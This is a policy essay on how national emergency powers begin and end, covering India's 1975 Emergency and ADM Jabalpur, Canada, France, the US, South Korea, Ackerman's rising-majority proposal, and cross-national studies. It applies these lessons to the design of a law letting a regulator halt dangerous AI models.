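On 27 June 1975 the President suspended the right of any person, including a foreigner, to go to court to enforce Articles 14, 21 and 22. The 1962 order had applied only to people detained under the Defence of India Ordinance, so a detainee could still ask a court whether officials had followed the Ordinance. The 1975 order had no such condition. The Supreme Court of India later called it, together with a January 1976 order covering Article 19, a "blanket ban" on enforcement.

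Detainees still filed petitions for habeas corpus, which require the authorities to justify a detention before a judge. The government argued that the courts had to dismiss these petitions without looking at the facts, because anyone who asked for release was in effect asking them to enforce Article 21. The High Courts of Andhra Pradesh, Kerala and Madras agreed. Six others held that a detainee could still show that the official had no authority or had broken the detention law's own rules. Some of these six also allowed a detainee to show that the official had acted in bad faith.

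On 28 April 1976 the Supreme Court of India overruled those six courts by four votes to one in *Additional District Magistrate, Jabalpur Vs. S. S. Shukla Etc. Etc* (1976), which lawyers usually call ADM Jabalpur. The majority held that nobody could challenge a detention under MISA by habeas corpus, even if the detention was illegal, malicious or based on irrelevant reasons.

The majority reasoned that Article 21 was the only source of a person's right to liberty against the state, so once the President had suspended its enforcement, a detainee had no other right to bring to court. The majority distinguished Makhan Singh on the ground that the 1975 order lacked the condition in the earlier order. Chief Justice A. N. Ray added that the courts had not lost any power, because the order only removed the detainee's standing to apply to them. He also thought that judges could not test detentions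 whose evidence had to stay secret for security reasons. The majority upheld a section of MISA, inserted during the emergency, that let the government withhold that evidence from the court.

Justice H. R. Khanna dissented, arguing that the state's duty not to imprison people without legal authority was older than Article 21 and survived its suspension. MISA still set conditions for detention, and in his view judges could ask whether officials had met them. Khanna denied that India's laws left life and liberty "at mercy of absolute power of the executive". The government later passed him over for chief justice and he resigned, as CaseOn notes. The Leaflet's *ADM Jabalpur at 50*, a memoir by a lawyer who watched the hearings, attributes the majority's decision to ambition. That motive is hard to prove, but a judge who ruled against the government did risk losing promotion.

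Khanna had the better argument, because on the majority's view courts could no longer enforce parliament's own limits on detention, although parliament had not repealed them. In Makhan Singh, the courts had stayed involved because of a condition in the President's 1962 order, which a later President could leave out. A developer's right to challenge a halt order therefore needs to be in the statute, where the official who issues the order can't remove it.

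### How the emergency ended

On 18 January 1977 Gandhi announced an election in a surprise radio broadcast. The constitution didn't require her to call one then, since parliament had twice extended its term and she could have waited until 1978. *Why Did Indira Gandhi Call for Elections in January 1977?*, published in Open and written by the son of her information adviser, considers several likely reasons for her decision.

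Voting took place from 16 to 20 March, while the emergency was still formally in force. Gandhi's Congress party lost. The acting President revoked the 1975 proclamation on 21 March, and the opposition Janata party took office three days later. He revoked the 1971 war proclamation on 27 March, under the new government.

Of the MISA detainees, 28,386 were held under declarations that tied their detention to the emergency. The Home Minister told parliament that all of them were released when the 1975 proclamation ended. It ended because the prime minister called an election she could have postponed and then accepted the result, and the original clause provided no remedy if a leader did neither. No court had ordered the detainees' release, and no expiry date had been reached.

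Few people faced consequences afterwards. The Shah Commission reported in 1978 and 1979, and parliament created two special courts in May 1979 to try cases from the emergency. The Janata government fell that July, Gandhi returned to power in January 1980, and no trials followed.

### What the 1978 reform would have changed

The 44th Amendment changed the emergency rules in response to these events. The President now needs the Cabinet's written decision before declaring an emergency, because Gandhi had gone to the President without consulting the Cabinet. Parliament must vote every six months to continue an emergency, because one declared over a two-week war had lasted five years. The amendment also barred the suspension of Article 21, which removed the legal basis for the ruling in ADM Jabalpur.

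Some of these safeguards would probably have done little in 1975. Gandhi's government passed three major constitutional amendments between July 1975 and the end of 1976, so it had the votes for the new special majority. The rule on Cabinet advice might have delayed the proclamation by only a few hours, since the ministers accepted it the next morning.

Protecting Article 21 would have mattered much more. Six High Courts were already willing to hear detainees, and the Supreme Court could not have stopped them on the grounds it used. Dropping "internal disturbance" would also have helped, because a court can check a claim of "armed rebellion" against the facts. Both changes depend on judges, whereas the safeguards Gandhi could have satisfied depended on her own party. The reform left one gap, because Parliament can still extend its own term during an emergency, as it did in 1976.

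The courts took longer to change course. In Minerva Mills (1980), the Supreme Court struck down parts of the 42nd Amendment, including a ban on judicial review of constitutional amendments. Justice Bhagwati, who had voted with the majority in ADM Jabalpur, wrote that courts could review a proclamation of emergency made in bad faith or on irrelevant grounds. But in Waman Rao (1981), which TaxTMI quotes, Chief Justice Chandrachud declined to decide whether courts could review a proclamation at all. He also found the court "ill-equipped" to say whether the government had been right to continue the emergency after the 1971 war, which is the question a court would have to answer to end an emergency whose cause had passed.

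In S. R. Bommai (1994), a nine-judge bench went further, holding that courts could review the central government's takeover of a state under Article 356, require the government to show relevant material for its decision, and restore a state legislature it had wrongly dissolved. The same reasoning probably extends to national emergencies, though Bommai did not concern one.

The Supreme Court overruled ADM Jabalpur in Puttaswamy (2017), a privacy case decided 41 years later, too late to help the detainees. The Pioneer's *The judgement that transformed India* notes that Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, who took part in the ruling, is the son of a judge from the 1976 majority. Mehrotra (2018), in *Habeas Corpus Case and Its Culmination*, treats Puttaswamy as the end of the story that began with ADM Jabalpur.

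### Does decades without an emergency show that the reform works?

India appears to have proclaimed no national emergency since 1977. In 2019 Chaudhuri counted only three, and the Press Information Bureau's June 2025 history mentions no later one. Governments have therefore tested the original clauses heavily but have never used the version with the safeguards. Nobody knows whether a court would now rule on a proclamation within days, or whether members of a governing party would vote against renewing one.

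A more favourable reading of the same record is that the higher threshold has made emergencies rare, as intended. India fought Pakistan around Kargil in 1999 and carried out air strikes on Pakistan in May 2025, both without a proclamation, whereas in 1962 and 1971 the government issued one within days. From 1989 to 2014 no party won a majority in the lower house on its own, so a prime minister who wanted an emergency would have needed the support of rivals. On this reading, the special majority requirement deterred governments from proclaiming emergencies without Parliament ever having to apply it.

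This argument has some merit, and Kargil is the best evidence for it. But the original clause also went unused from 1950 to 1962, and that did not show it was safe. Fear of voters, rather than the text, may have restrained later governments. The Deccan Herald suggests that the memory of Gandhi's defeat at the polls may prevent another abuse, and voters could have punished her just as severely if parliament had not amended the clause.

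Governments have also had other powers to use. *Supreme But Not Infallible* (2004) recalls that members of the Constituent Assembly, when debating Article 356, hoped it would "remain a dead letter", but central governments used it many times. South First claims that India now lives under an "undeclared Emergency". That judgment is partisan, but a government that can get what it wants through ordinary law has little reason to try to proclaim an emergency. Chaudhuri adds that later governments excused their pressure on the press by saying it was not as bad as the Emergency.

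The years without a proclamation are therefore fair evidence that the reform makes an emergency harder to start, but they do not show whether it would end one on time, because no emergency has begun under the new rules. This gap matters more for AI than for India. A country can reasonably hope never to suspend its citizens' rights again, but legislators who give a regulator power to halt dangerous models expect the regulator to use it, perhaps several times a year. Such a law most needs safeguards for ending an order.

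## How emergencies have ended in other countries

India's parliament can end an emergency through written procedures but has never had to use them. Other countries have tested similar procedures. Among them, only South Korea's legislature forced an unwilling leader to end an emergency at once. In Canada and France, the government ended the emergency when it was ready, though the law probably affected the timing. In the United States, a president continued an emergency after both houses of Congress had voted to end it.

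| Emergency | Main ending device | What ended it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2022 | 30-day expiry, votes in both houses | The government revoked it while the Senate was debating | 9 days |
| France, 2015–17 | 12-day expiry unless parliament extends | It lapsed after parliament had made similar powers part of ordinary law | Nearly 2 years |
| United States, 1979 (Iran) | Annual renewal by the president | Nothing so far | More than 45 years |
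| United States, 2019 (border) | Resolution of Congress | The next president revoked it | 23 months |
| South Korea, 2024 | Binding vote of the legislature | That vote | About 6 hours |

### Canada: short terms and an early vote

Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) lets the cabinet declare a public order emergency if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a threat to Canada's security amounts to a national emergency that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. The Act doesn't suspend rights. Its preamble keeps the government bound by the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, so emergency orders are ordinary restrictions on rights, as an American halt order would be.

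A declaration takes effect at once and lapses after 30 days. Within seven sitting days, ministers must ask both houses of parliament to confirm it, and either house can end it by voting no. Twenty members of the House of Commons or ten senators can also force a later vote on revoking it. Debate on their motion is limited to ten hours, so the government's supporters cannot prevent a vote by prolonging the debate.

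The cabinet can continue the emergency for up to another 30 days only if it again has reasonable grounds to believe that the emergency will persist. India's Article 352 does not require this fresh finding. The cabinet must also review every order it has made and revoke those it no longer needs. Parliament then votes on a list of the remaining orders, and either house can strike out individual orders. The cabinet can continue an emergency in just part of the country, which would have solved the Indian government's problem in 1967. The Act does not limit how many times an emergency can be continued.

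Canada's government first used the Emergencies Act on 14 February 2022, against border blockades and a protest over COVID-19 rules that had filled central Ottawa with vehicles. The emergency measures banned some public assemblies and required banks to freeze the accounts of designated people. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration a week later by 185 votes to 151 (*Vote No. 32*, 2022). The government had no majority and relied on the New Democrats. Their leader said the party would withdraw its support once it thought the measures unnecessary, the National Observer reported. The government revoked the declaration two days after the vote, while the Senate was still debating it.

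Police had cleared the streets of Ottawa by then, so ministers had little further use for the powers. They also faced a Senate vote and the possible loss of an ally's support, and by mid-March they would have had to justify keeping the powers. The early vote probably helped keep the emergency short, but it is hard to know how long ministers would have kept the powers without it.

The Act also requires an inquiry after every emergency and a report to parliament within 360 days. The Public Order Emergency Commission, under Justice Paul Rouleau, published more than 2,000 pages in February 2023 and found that the government had met the Act's "very high threshold". According to CPAC's *The Commission's Report* (2023), Rouleau added that he did not find the factual basis overwhelming and that reasonable people could disagree with him.

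In the Federal Court's *Canadian Constitution Foundation v. Attorney General of Canada* (2024), Justice Richard Mosley held that the emergency declaration was unreasonable and exceeded the government's powers under the Emergencies Act, and that the orders violated free expression and the protection against unreasonable searches. The case was moot because the emergency had ended 23 months earlier, but he chose to decide it. According to Torys' *Federal Court finds Emergencies Act orders exceed government's powers* (2024), the court held that the Act's accountability procedures do not replace judicial review.

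The government appealed and lost in January 2026. The Federal Court of Appeal found that ministers had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that existing laws could not resolve the situation, according to a summary of the ruling, *2026 FCA 6* (2026). Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) notes that this is unusual, because common law courts have generally deferred to governments on whether an emergency exists. The Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) shows that the court agreed in October 2026 to hear a further appeal. Filings are due until May 2027, so the ruling will come more than five years after the emergency, which lasted nine days.

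Judicial review therefore did nothing to end this emergency, although it may make the next government more careful. An AI statute that sets deadlines for the regulator should probably set one for the court too.

### France: six extensions, then permanent powers

A 1955 statute lets French ministers declare a state of emergency by decree, but the emergency lapses after twelve days unless parliament passes a law to extend it. Ministers declared one on 14 November 2015, the day after terrorists killed 130 people in Paris and Saint-Denis. Parliament extended it six times.

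The deputy Didier Paris gave the reasons for these extensions in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles* (2017). The third, in May 2016, covered the European football championship and the Tour de France, and withdrew the power to search homes on an official's order. It was due to expire on 26 July. On 14 July President François Hollande announced that he would let the emergency lapse. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, and within a week parliament had extended the emergency for six months and restored the searches.

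The fifth extension disabled a safeguard in the 1955 statute, under which an extension lapsed automatically soon after the government resigned or the National Assembly was dissolved. A dissolution had ended the first French emergency, in Algeria, in December 1955. The government was bound to resign after the elections of spring 2017, and Didier Paris reports that parliament passed the fifth extension partly to prevent the emergency from lapsing then. A parliamentary majority can remove an automatic ending if it is written in an ordinary statute.

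Officials used the powers mostly at the start. They ordered about 4,500 searches by the end of June 2017, nearly half of them in the first twelve days. In the last six months of that period they carried out 161. The searches led prosecutors in the capital to open 30 investigations for terrorist conspiracy. The government replied that this number was too narrow a measure of the searches' value, since the early ones also served to check suspicions and disrupt extremist networks. Even so, the searches were much easier to justify in the first fortnight than in the second year.

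Requiring officials to renew each house arrest order separately seems to have worked better. France's Constitutional Council imposed this requirement in December 2015, when it ruled that the orders do not continue automatically when parliament extends an emergency. The number of people under house arrest fell sharply after the first extension period, to 62 by June 2017. A similar rule for AI would make a regulator reconsider each halted model instead of renewing a whole list.

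The trigger did little to end the emergency. The statute requires an "imminent peril", but in June 2017 the Conseil d'Etat advised in its *Avis sur un projet de loi* (2017) that a persistent threat of high intensity still qualified. If a threat can remain imminent for nineteen months, the requirement no longer limits how long an emergency can last. The same could happen with a halt law that applied to "imminent" risks from AI, because some of those risks may never go away.

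The French government used a new security law to exit its state of emergency, which ended on 1 November 2017, just after the law passed. Terra Nova's *État d'urgence, terrorisme et sécurité intérieure* (2018) notes that the law's first four articles drew on measures used during the emergency, such as closing places of worship. In *Fausse sortie de l'état d'urgence, vrai recul de l'Etat de droit* (2017), the French human rights league (LDH) called this a false exit. Larrivé, Ciotti and other deputies instead proposed another year of emergency in *Amendement n° CL7* (2017), which was rejected.

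Didier Paris, who supported France's new law, reasonably argued that its versions of the emergency powers had stronger safeguards and applied only to terrorism. Searches now needed a judge's approval. But the four articles were due to expire at the end of 2020, and parliament first postponed the expiry and then, in July 2021, made the powers permanent. Similarly, an AI regulator might lift a halt order only after writing its terms into a permanent licence. That might be a good result if legislators debated the permanent rule on its merits, but French legislators passed the law partly because they wanted to end the emergency.

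### The United States: renewal by signature

In September 1978, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended most of the powers that US presidents still held under four old proclamations, the oldest from 1933. Its rules for new emergencies have worked much less well.

A national emergency in the United States expires each year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. The notice requires no vote and no new finding that a court or Congress must accept. President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979. The hostages came home in January 1981, but later presidents have kept renewing the emergency. Dozens of others are also in force. One declared in August 2001 kept export controls in force for 17 years after the statute authorizing them lapsed.

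The 1976 Act originally let both houses of Congress end an emergency by a resolution that did not need the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president, who can veto it. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to comply. Since then, if the president vetoes a resolution to end an emergency, Congress has needed a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto.

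President Donald Trump's border emergency of February 2019 showed the effect of the change. Congress had refused him the money he wanted for a border wall, and the declaration let him use military construction funds instead. Most of the public disapproved, according to polls cited by Weitzman (2021), one of which found 55 per cent against and 37 per cent in favour. The House voted to end the emergency and the Senate agreed by 59 votes to 41, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the two-thirds required. The emergency continued until President Joe Biden revoked it on his first day in office. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency by resolution in April 2023, but Biden signed the resolution and had already planned to end that emergency a month later.

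In India, continuing an emergency takes a two-thirds vote, whereas in the United States it is those who want to end one who need two-thirds. Any AI bill that lets legislators cancel a halt order should therefore state whether the order stays in force or lapses if they fail to agree.

American courts have been more willing to limit emergency powers than to end emergencies. Hickey's *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs* (2026) recounts that in 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 to impose tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) reports that on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the statute does not authorise tariffs. The vote was six to three.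 According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the Court distinguished a power to "regulate" imports from the power to tax, which belongs to Congress.

The court struck down the tariffs without deciding whether trade deficits were an emergency. It ruled about ten months after Trump announced the broadest tariffs, which is quick compared with Canada or India. A clear limit on what an official may do seems easier for a court to enforce than a limit on when an emergency exists. A halt order that relied on a broad word in an older statute could fail as the tariffs did.

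### South Korea: a vote that bound the president

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, accusing the opposition of anti-state activities. A military decree banned all political activity, including the work of the National Assembly, and placed the media under military control. However, Article 77 of the constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demands it.

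Soldiers entered the parliament building while staff blocked doorways with furniture and some members climbed the perimeter fence to get in. At about 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 members voted to end martial law, with none against. The 190 included 18 members of Yoon's party. Yoon waited more than three hours before announcing that he would comply, and his cabinet approved the end of martial law at about 4.30 a.m. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

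South Korea's rule for lifting martial law was simple enough to use in the middle of the night. It required 151 votes and no presidential signature, and members did not have to wait for a special sitting, which in India can take up to 14 days to convene.

Luck and politics mattered too. The opposition already had a majority, and many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force. If the soldiers had reached the chamber an hour earlier, Article 77 might have been worthless. Members could also easily tell that the country was not at war. A legislature would find it much harder to decide overnight whether a halted AI model was still dangerous.

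### What treaties require

International law gives more guidance on when an emergency should end than on who should end it. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty on these rights, sets the usual high threshold for suspending them (derogation) and requires an official proclamation. Each measure must be strictly required by the situation and must not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. States may not suspend some rights, including the right to life and freedom from torture, but they may suspend freedom of expression. A state must notify the other parties when it ends a suspension, but the article sets no limit on how long the suspension can last.

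Under the Siracusa Principles, which a group of legal experts drew up in 1984, a state should end its derogation as soon as it can bring the emergency under control, then restore all rights in full and review the lasting effects of its measures. National law should provide for prompt and periodic review by the legislature. The principles also rule out measures based merely on fear of a potential danger, a standard that a government would find hard to meet if it wanted to act before an AI model had caused harm.

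The principles are not binding, and the UN committee that monitors the Covenant cannot order a government to end an emergency. Treaty standards have more force when national law adopts them, as South Africa's constitution does by requiring emergency laws to be consistent with the country's international obligations.

### Ackerman's rising majorities and South Africa's version

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to make emergencies harder to continue the longer they last. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman 2004) argues that terrorist attacks rarely threaten a strong democracy's survival, but they create panic, which tempts politicians to restrict liberty permanently. Ackerman's "supermajoritarian escalator" would let the executive act alone for one week, or two if the legislature was not in session. After that, each renewal would need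 more votes.

In a legislature of 100 members, all voting, his numbers work out as follows:

| Vote | Votes needed to continue | Opponents needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Within the first week or two | 51 | 50 |
| Two months later | 60 | 41 |
| Four months later | 70 | 31 |
| Six months later, then every two months | 80 | 21 |

An emergency with only 79 supporters after six months would end. The government could not declare a new one the next day with 51 votes, because the number of votes required would fall in two-month steps, just as it had risen.

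Ackerman expected the rule to change behaviour well before anyone lost a vote. A president who would soon need the opposition's support would use the powers more cautiously. Legislators afraid of looking weak could vote yes at first and no later. He also saw that the rule would tempt the government to hide its mistakes, so he wanted opposition members to have a majority on the oversight committees and see every document immediately.

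Under the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996*, a state of emergency lasts 21 days. A majority of all members of the National Assembly can extend it for up to three months, and every later extension needs 60 per cent. The Assembly must debate each extension in public. Any competent court can rule on whether the declaration or an extension is valid, and no emergency law can excuse officials for unlawful acts.

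Ackerman admired South Africa's rule but thought its 60 per cent threshold too low. In the 1999 election the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats, so it could have supplied the required 240 votes alone and renewed an emergency indefinitely. Under Ackerman's rising thresholds, it would have needed 14 votes from other parties at the 70 per cent stage and 54 at the 80 per cent stage. The protection is stronger now, though the text has not changed, because the party won only 159 seats in 2024 and would need other parties' votes even for a first extension.

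South Africa appears never to have used this clause. During riots in July 2021, the government sent in the army without declaring a state of emergency. At the time, the Daily Maverick (2021) described the clause's threshold as exceptionally high. For COVID-19, the government used a disaster management statute that lets a minister extend the powers a month at a time without a vote in parliament. The resulting state of disaster lasted from March 2020 to April 2022. The 60 per cent rule, like India's reformed clauses, may have discouraged governments from declaring emergencies, but it has never ended one.

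France's experience suggests how requiring a larger majority for each renewal might work under pressure. The Revue Politique et Parlementaire observed that the near-unanimous support of November 2015 seemed to persist through the renewals up to July 2016, so an 80 per cent rule would probably not have stopped the extension after the Nice attack. Ackerman accepted that repeated attacks could prolong an emergency. The rule would work best when the danger had faded but the government's party still voted for renewal out of loyalty.

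The weakness of Ackerman's rule is that a minority could end an emergency too soon. He criticised Poland's limit of 90 days plus one 60-day extension because the power ends even if the danger continues. His own rule carries a smaller version of that risk. If a halted AI model were as dangerous in the seventh month as in the first, 21 of a legislature's 100 members could still put it back on the market, perhaps after heavy lobbying by its developer.

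A halt law could instead raise the standard of evidence at each renewal. An early warning might justify the first order, while a second renewal might require new tests by someone independent of both the regulator and the company. Each renewal would still be harder to get than the last, as in Ackerman's proposal, but the outcome would depend more on evidence about the model than on the size of the governing party.

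## What cross-national studies and surveys show about emergency powers

Researchers who have compared the effects of emergency clauses across many countries have learned a fair amount about when governments declare emergencies and what tends to happen afterwards, but much less about what makes emergencies end. Most of their results are correlations with more than one plausible explanation.

### How the clauses differ

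The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have done much of the cross-national work on emergency powers. They score constitutions on an Index of Emergency Powers. One half of the index measures how easily a government can declare an emergency, based on who declares it, who must approve it and which grounds the constitution accepts. The other half measures the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, censoring the media or seizing property. Each half runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores for constitutions that favour the government.

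*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of their book on the subject, applies the index to 351 constitutions, some of them defunct. Democracies and autocracies have the same average score, 0.31. The chapter also traces how the clauses have changed:

| Share of emergency constitutions in which | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| the head of state may declare an emergency | 59% (1950) | 81% (2017) |
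| someone else must approve the declaration | 44% (1950) | 56% (2017) |
| the government may suspend rights | 70% (1950) | 69% (2017) |
| nobody may dissolve the legislature during an emergency | 3.9% (1979) | 15% (2017) |
| there is a time limit and the legislature decides on extensions | just under 19% (1979) | 35.9% (2017) |

Time limits have become more common, but nearly two-thirds of these constitutions still lack the combination in the last row. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* argues that constitutions address how emergencies start far more than how they end, and these figures support that.

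The index has two weaknesses. It leaves out ordinary statutes, so it misses France's 1955 law and Canada's Emergencies Act. It also gives its six parts equal weight, because there is no accepted theory of which part matters most.

### When governments declare emergencies

At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) found that governments declared more emergencies over natural disasters where the constitution made declaring one easy, but not more over political turmoil. A government that fears a coup will probably declare an emergency however hard the procedure is, but it has more choice after a flood.

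Countries with no emergency clause declared emergencies more often than countries with one, and they usually did so under ordinary statutes. This is a simple comparison, so it doesn't show that adopting a clause would lead a country to declare fewer emergencies. But it fits Krishnamachari's view that governments obtain emergency powers by one means or another.

COVID-19 allowed a better test, because the virus reached almost every country within a few months. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, tracked emergency declarations in 158 countries day by day. Governments were more likely to declare an emergency when doing so gave them more power, while the ease of declaring one made no clear difference. They were also more likely to declare one as recorded infections rose, so the paper's conclusion that the severity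 of the epidemic was irrelevant goes too far.

Governments also used other powers instead of declaring an emergency. Among democracies whose emergency clauses offer the government little, 79 per cent of those with weak executive decree powers declared an emergency, compared with 41 per cent of those with strong decree powers. India imposed its national lockdown by executive order, without proclaiming an emergency. Officials may likewise keep using export controls if the procedure for an AI halt law is much stricter.

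### Whether stronger powers help or harm

If emergency powers work as intended, fewer people should die in disasters where governments have more of these powers. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, tested this on up to 1,511 annual observations of 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They compared deaths from natural disasters after allowing for the number of people affected, national income, population, region and type of government.

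They found more deaths where the powers were stronger. They estimate that a country one standard deviation above the average on the powers half of the index had roughly 16 per cent more deaths. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the pattern. They favour the explanation that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power instead of saving lives.

If the powers themselves caused deaths, the effect should be stronger when a government had actually declared an emergency. The study found no significant difference, though its estimates are imprecise and it may have missed one. Bjørnskov and Voigt found no sign that disaster-prone countries write stronger clauses, which rules out one alternative explanation. But countries with sweeping emergency clauses may also have weaker public services or worse building standards, which could explain the deaths. The study measures these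 only roughly.

The evidence on rights is even weaker. The study reports that rights suffer more where declaring an emergency is easy, but the estimates for both human rights indices in its main table are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Earlier findings conflict. Bjørnskov and Voigt recount that Davenport found less repression in countries with emergency clauses, while Keith and Poe found more abuses where the clauses constrained the executive more tightly.

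*When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) covers terrorism and emergency declarations in 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. Repression rose substantially after governments declared an emergency, and countries already under one were more likely to suffer further attacks. The second result may only mean that governments declare emergencies during terrorist campaigns.

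Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, judged 115 of 853 emergency declarations unlawful, or about 13 per cent. They counted emergencies that a government declared unlawfully, conducted in breach of the constitution, or extended past the constitutional time limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and emergencies over political turmoil were more often unlawful than those over natural disasters.

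Emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them, most likely because the government had one more rule it could break. A country with almost no limits on emergencies would have very few unconstitutional ones, so a low rate of unlawful orders would not show that an AI halt law had good safeguards.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney combined records of declared emergencies in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 with expert ratings of each country's democracy, which show 54 cases of substantial decline or breakdown. In *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), they found that a democracy was 59 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), a revised version of the paper, put the figure at 75 per cent.

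These percentages are relative. If a democracy normally had a 2 per cent chance of declining in a given year, a 59 per cent increase would raise it to about 3.2 per cent. But the declines were usually serious. The researchers' own summary in Good Authority, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), reports that 86 per cent of the democracies that declined during an emergency eventually collapsed.

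Selection makes it hard to measure how emergencies affect democracy, because troubled governments are more likely to declare them. Imagine 100 democracies, of which 20 are in serious political trouble. Half of the troubled ones declare an emergency, and so do a tenth of the calm ones. Suppose a troubled democracy has a 20 per cent chance of declining and a calm one 2 per cent, whether or not it declares an emergency. On average, 12 per cent of the countries with an emergency will decline, against about 4 per cent of the others, so emergencies would appear to roughly triple the risk even though they have no effect.

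Researchers try to correct for this by comparing countries that are otherwise alike. Lührmann and Rooney controlled for factors such as economic development and inequality, but these change slowly and reveal little about sudden crises, such as the coup attempt days before Turkey's 2016 emergency. The 2019 paper acknowledges this limit, calling emergencies "a potential symptom of a seriously ill democracy" that may also speed up the illness. Emergencies could be both a symptom and a cause of democratic decline, and the correlation cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

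Rooney's dissertation, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, covers 147 constitutions and more than 500 amendments in democracies since 1816. It tries to correct for selection, since the strength of a country's emergency powers may itself reflect the dangers it faces. To do this, it uses the constitution's overall level of detail to predict the strength of those powers. The method works only if a detailed constitution affects conflict only through emergency powers. That is debatable, because countries whose drafters distrust their leaders may write longer constitutions and also avoid wars for other reasons. The dissertation also raises the possibility, which simpler studies ignore, that leaders may invite a crisis to gain access to emergency powers.

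### Which governments admit to suspending rights

*Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) examined 1,193 cases from 1977 to 2007, each a year in which a particular treaty member faced an emergency. Governments gave notice of a derogation in only about a fifth of them. Stable democracies whose courts could overrule the executive were the most likely to give notice. Stable democracies in general were also more likely to state which rights they were suspending and for how long.

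They argue that such governments must answer to voters and judges, and use the notice to show that the suspension is temporary and lawful. Governments that nobody can hold to account have less reason to give notice. A count of notices is therefore a poor measure of abuse. The same would be true of halt orders, because a regulator that publishes every order will look harsher than one that privately asks the company to stop.

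Accountability did less to shorten derogations, as neither stable democracy nor strong courts systematically predicted how long one lasted. Countries that had them usually derogated briefly when political violence was low and for long periods when it was high. Five of these countries, including Britain and Israel, derogated for at least five years in a row. The measure of court strength is also crude because it records whether courts can review the executive, but not whether they do.

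*Pandemic Pass?* reports that the countries that derogated during COVID-19 were not mainly the strong democracies that the earlier study would predict. The earlier finding was based largely on wars and unrest, and may not apply to an epidemic, let alone to AI.

### Whether legislatures and courts kept control during COVID-19

*The Bound Executive* (Ginsburg and Versteeg, 2020) surveyed more than 100 countries and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had often constrained national leaders during a crisis, contrary to the common belief that such checks disappear. Legislatures supervised the response and in many cases passed new laws for it. In an early draft of the study, 58 per cent of the countries had relied on legislation, while 36 per cent had declared a state of emergency.

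Bjørnskov and Voigt are less optimistic about the same events. They argue that executives must have been trying to exceed their powers, because top courts heard dozens of claims that they had. Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, published an assessment that executives had led the response in most states. These views are compatible, since a government can lead the response and still lose in court.

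Part of the disagreement is over what counts as control. A legislature can meet every week without ever questioning a minister, so the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) recorded separately, for 65 countries, whether the legislature sat, whether it oversaw the government's first response, and whether that oversight continued through the summer of 2020.

Bjørnskov and Voigt collected 132 incidents in which governments arrested journalists, stopped them from reporting or restricted the media in other ways. Governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to do these things than governments that had not. But 52 per cent of autocracies with strong emergency clauses arrested journalists, compared with 16 per cent of those with weak ones. There was no clear difference among democracies. It's hard to tell whether the clauses encouraged the arrests or harsher autocrats had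 written stronger clauses.

### Expiry dates and public support

Cross-national research does not seem to have tested whether expiry dates make emergencies end sooner. Bjørnskov and Voigt sensibly recommend a clear time limit and a rule that laws passed during an emergency lapse when it ends, but they do not test either measure statistically. A test of expiry dates would have to separate emergencies that lapsed from those that a legislature renewed automatically, and check whether the government had moved its emergency powers into permanent law, as France's did.

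American states might provide better evidence. According to Reason, at least 47 states considered limiting their governors' emergency powers after COVID-19, and more than two dozen approved limits, including time limits in some states. Researchers could compare a state before and after its reform, using neighbouring states as a check. That would avoid many of the problems of comparing countries as different as Norway and Peru.

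Voters could also put pressure on a government to end an emergency. Governments in the terrorism study declared fewer emergencies in election years, which suggests that they expected voters to dislike emergencies. PoliSciData's *Why the Pandemic Didn't Expand Public Support for Executive Power* describes an experiment with more than 8,000 American adults. Researchers randomly described a policy as either the president's unilateral act or the product of the legislative process, then checked whether responses varied with how severe the pandemic was for each respondent and in their area. The pandemic did not increase support for presidential power. The experiment did not vary how long a policy would last, so it can't show whether an expiry date makes people more willing to accept a policy.

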